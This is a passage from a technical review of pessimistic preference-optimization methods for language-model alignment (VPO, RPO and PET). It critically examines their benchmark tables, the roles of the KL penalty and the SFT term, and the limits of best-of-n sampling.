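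The paper reports accuracy only as curves. VPO was the most accurate method on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. The experiment doesn't show that pessimism is the cause, because the penalty here amounts to supervised training on the correct answers. The comparison didn't include a model trained only on those answers, which would have separated the two explanations. The data also contain no lucky wins, since the correct answer wins every comparison. The penalty may have helped by keeping probability on the correct letter instead of on text that appears in no comparison, like response c in the RPO example.

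Liu and colleagues tested RPO on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, using about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and on a fine-tuned Gemma-7B, using a smaller mixture of preference data. They used the distribution of preferred responses as the baseline, so RPO was DPO plus supervised training on those responses. GPT-4 judged the responses to 150 held-out examples for each model and to the two public benchmarks.

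| | Mistral: start | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RPO | Gemma: start | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 7.19 | 21.15 | 23.28 | 8.35 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, plain win rate | 4.69 | 17.27 | 21.01 | 4.61 | 13.69 | 13.85 |
| RPO's win rate against each, held-out prompts | 79.0 | 56.0 | – | 71.7 | 54.0 | – |

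RPO scores higher than DPO everywhere in the table, but most of the differences are small. With 150 examples, a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so win rates of 56% and 54% are hard to distinguish from an even split. The Gemma models are nearly tied on AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues report results from one random seed.

If the $\eta=0.005$ reported for the Mistral setting is the same $\eta$ as in the objective, then $\alpha=N\eta$ is about 300 for 60,000 comparisons, close to the $\sqrt N\approx245$ prescribed by VPO's theorem. But in the online experiments and the bandit simulations, the weights used differed from the theoretical ones by orders of magnitude.

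RPO also kept the log-probability of preferred responses higher during training than DPO did, which Liu and colleagues present as evidence of less overoptimization. But minimizing RPO's loss directly pushes this log-probability up, so it would have risen whether or not the responses got better. Their tests on questions with objectively correct answers are more informative. They trained the Gemma model again, this time dividing the SFT term by response length.

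| | Start | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The 4.6-point lead on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is more than twice its standard error. This is the best evidence that the added term helps, but the gain could again come from either pessimism about rewards or simply imitating good answers.

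Liu and colleagues also extend their guarantee to new prompts, but the bound grows by the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in training. To check this ratio, they plot the first two principal components of the prompts' embeddings and find that the benchmarks overlap with the training data. The embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so overlap in two components is weak evidence that the ratio is small.

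All the language models in these tests are old by now. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B from 2023, and Gemma-7B from early 2024. The results don't show whether the penalty still helps much larger models trained on more and better comparisons.

### A pessimistic reward model without the KL penalty

VPO and RPO don't train a separate reward model, and both need the KL term to get from a reward to its optimal policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) argues that this term causes too much pessimism, because it rules out good policies just for being far from the data. Its method, PET, drops the KL term but keeps the value penalty, which it applies to the reward model itself.

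PET replaces the closed-form optimal policy with best-of-$n$ sampling, which they call rejection sampling. The learner draws $n$ responses from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Call this policy $\pi_{r,n}$. In the notation used here, PET looks for

$$\max_r\Big\{\ell(r)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r,n}}r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}r(x,y)\big]\Big\}.$$

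The penalty is the optimal value among best-of-$n$ policies. The best choice among $n$ responses is the one with the highest $r$, so sampling solves the inner maximization without any training. The reference policy serves as the calibration policy.

Training starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, the learner samples responses to a batch of prompts and finds those the current model scores highest. The learner then updates the model to lower these responses' rewards relative to those of reference responses, while still fitting the recorded preferences. A response that scores highest only because the model overrates it loses its advantage, because no recorded preference supports its high reward. The developer can then use any method to optimize a policy on the finished reward model.

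Our own calculation for the example with responses A, B and C shows how this differs from VPO. Let the base and reference policies be uniform and $n=2$. The response with the highest reward then wins with probability 5/9, the middle one with 3/9 and the lowest with 1/9. If C has the highest reward, the penalty lowers it, since 5/9 exceeds C's reference probability of 1/3. If C has the lowest, the penalty raises it. Between A and B the penalty's slope is zero, so C's reward can take any value there. At $\alpha=2$ the fitted probability that A beats B falls from 0.75 to 0.64, but A is still the greedy choice. Greedy optimization is safe in this example because the reward of C, the untested response, can't exceed A's.

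Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic reward does about as well as with any other reward whose resulting policy the data cover. On the TL;DR summarization data, best-of-$n$ sampling with the ordinary reward model won 32.0% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and PET raised this to 39.2%. They also used PPO to train a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. This policy moved far from the data distribution but still performed about as well as DPO and RPO, or better. On the IMDB film reviews, where the true reward is known, it scored significantly higher than the baselines.

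These results support the claim that KL regularization becomes unnecessary, but the theorem covers only part of it. Best-of-$n$ sampling already limits how far a policy can move from the base policy. A response can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, so its probability can grow at most $n$-fold, and the KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\log n$ (2.8 for $n=16$). PET therefore trains the reward model only against policies within this limit. PPO without a KL penalty can exceed the limit and reach responses that the base policy almost never produces and whose rewards PET training never lowered. PPO's success on these data sets is an experimental finding, and a stronger optimizer might still find responses that the reward model overrates.

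RPO's theorem also implies that the KL term does less harm than the criticism suggests. With $\beta=1/\sqrt N$, the term adds only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/\sqrt N$ to the bound, which is about 0.04 for 60,000 comparisons and a target policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy. But this makes $\beta$ about 0.004, and the RPO experiments used values from 0.01 to 0.5. The excess pessimism may therefore come more from the larger $\beta$ used in practice than from the KL term itself. PET doesn't require choosing $\beta$, but it is more complicated than DPO because the developer has to train a separate reward model and sample $n$ responses per prompt throughout fine-tuning.
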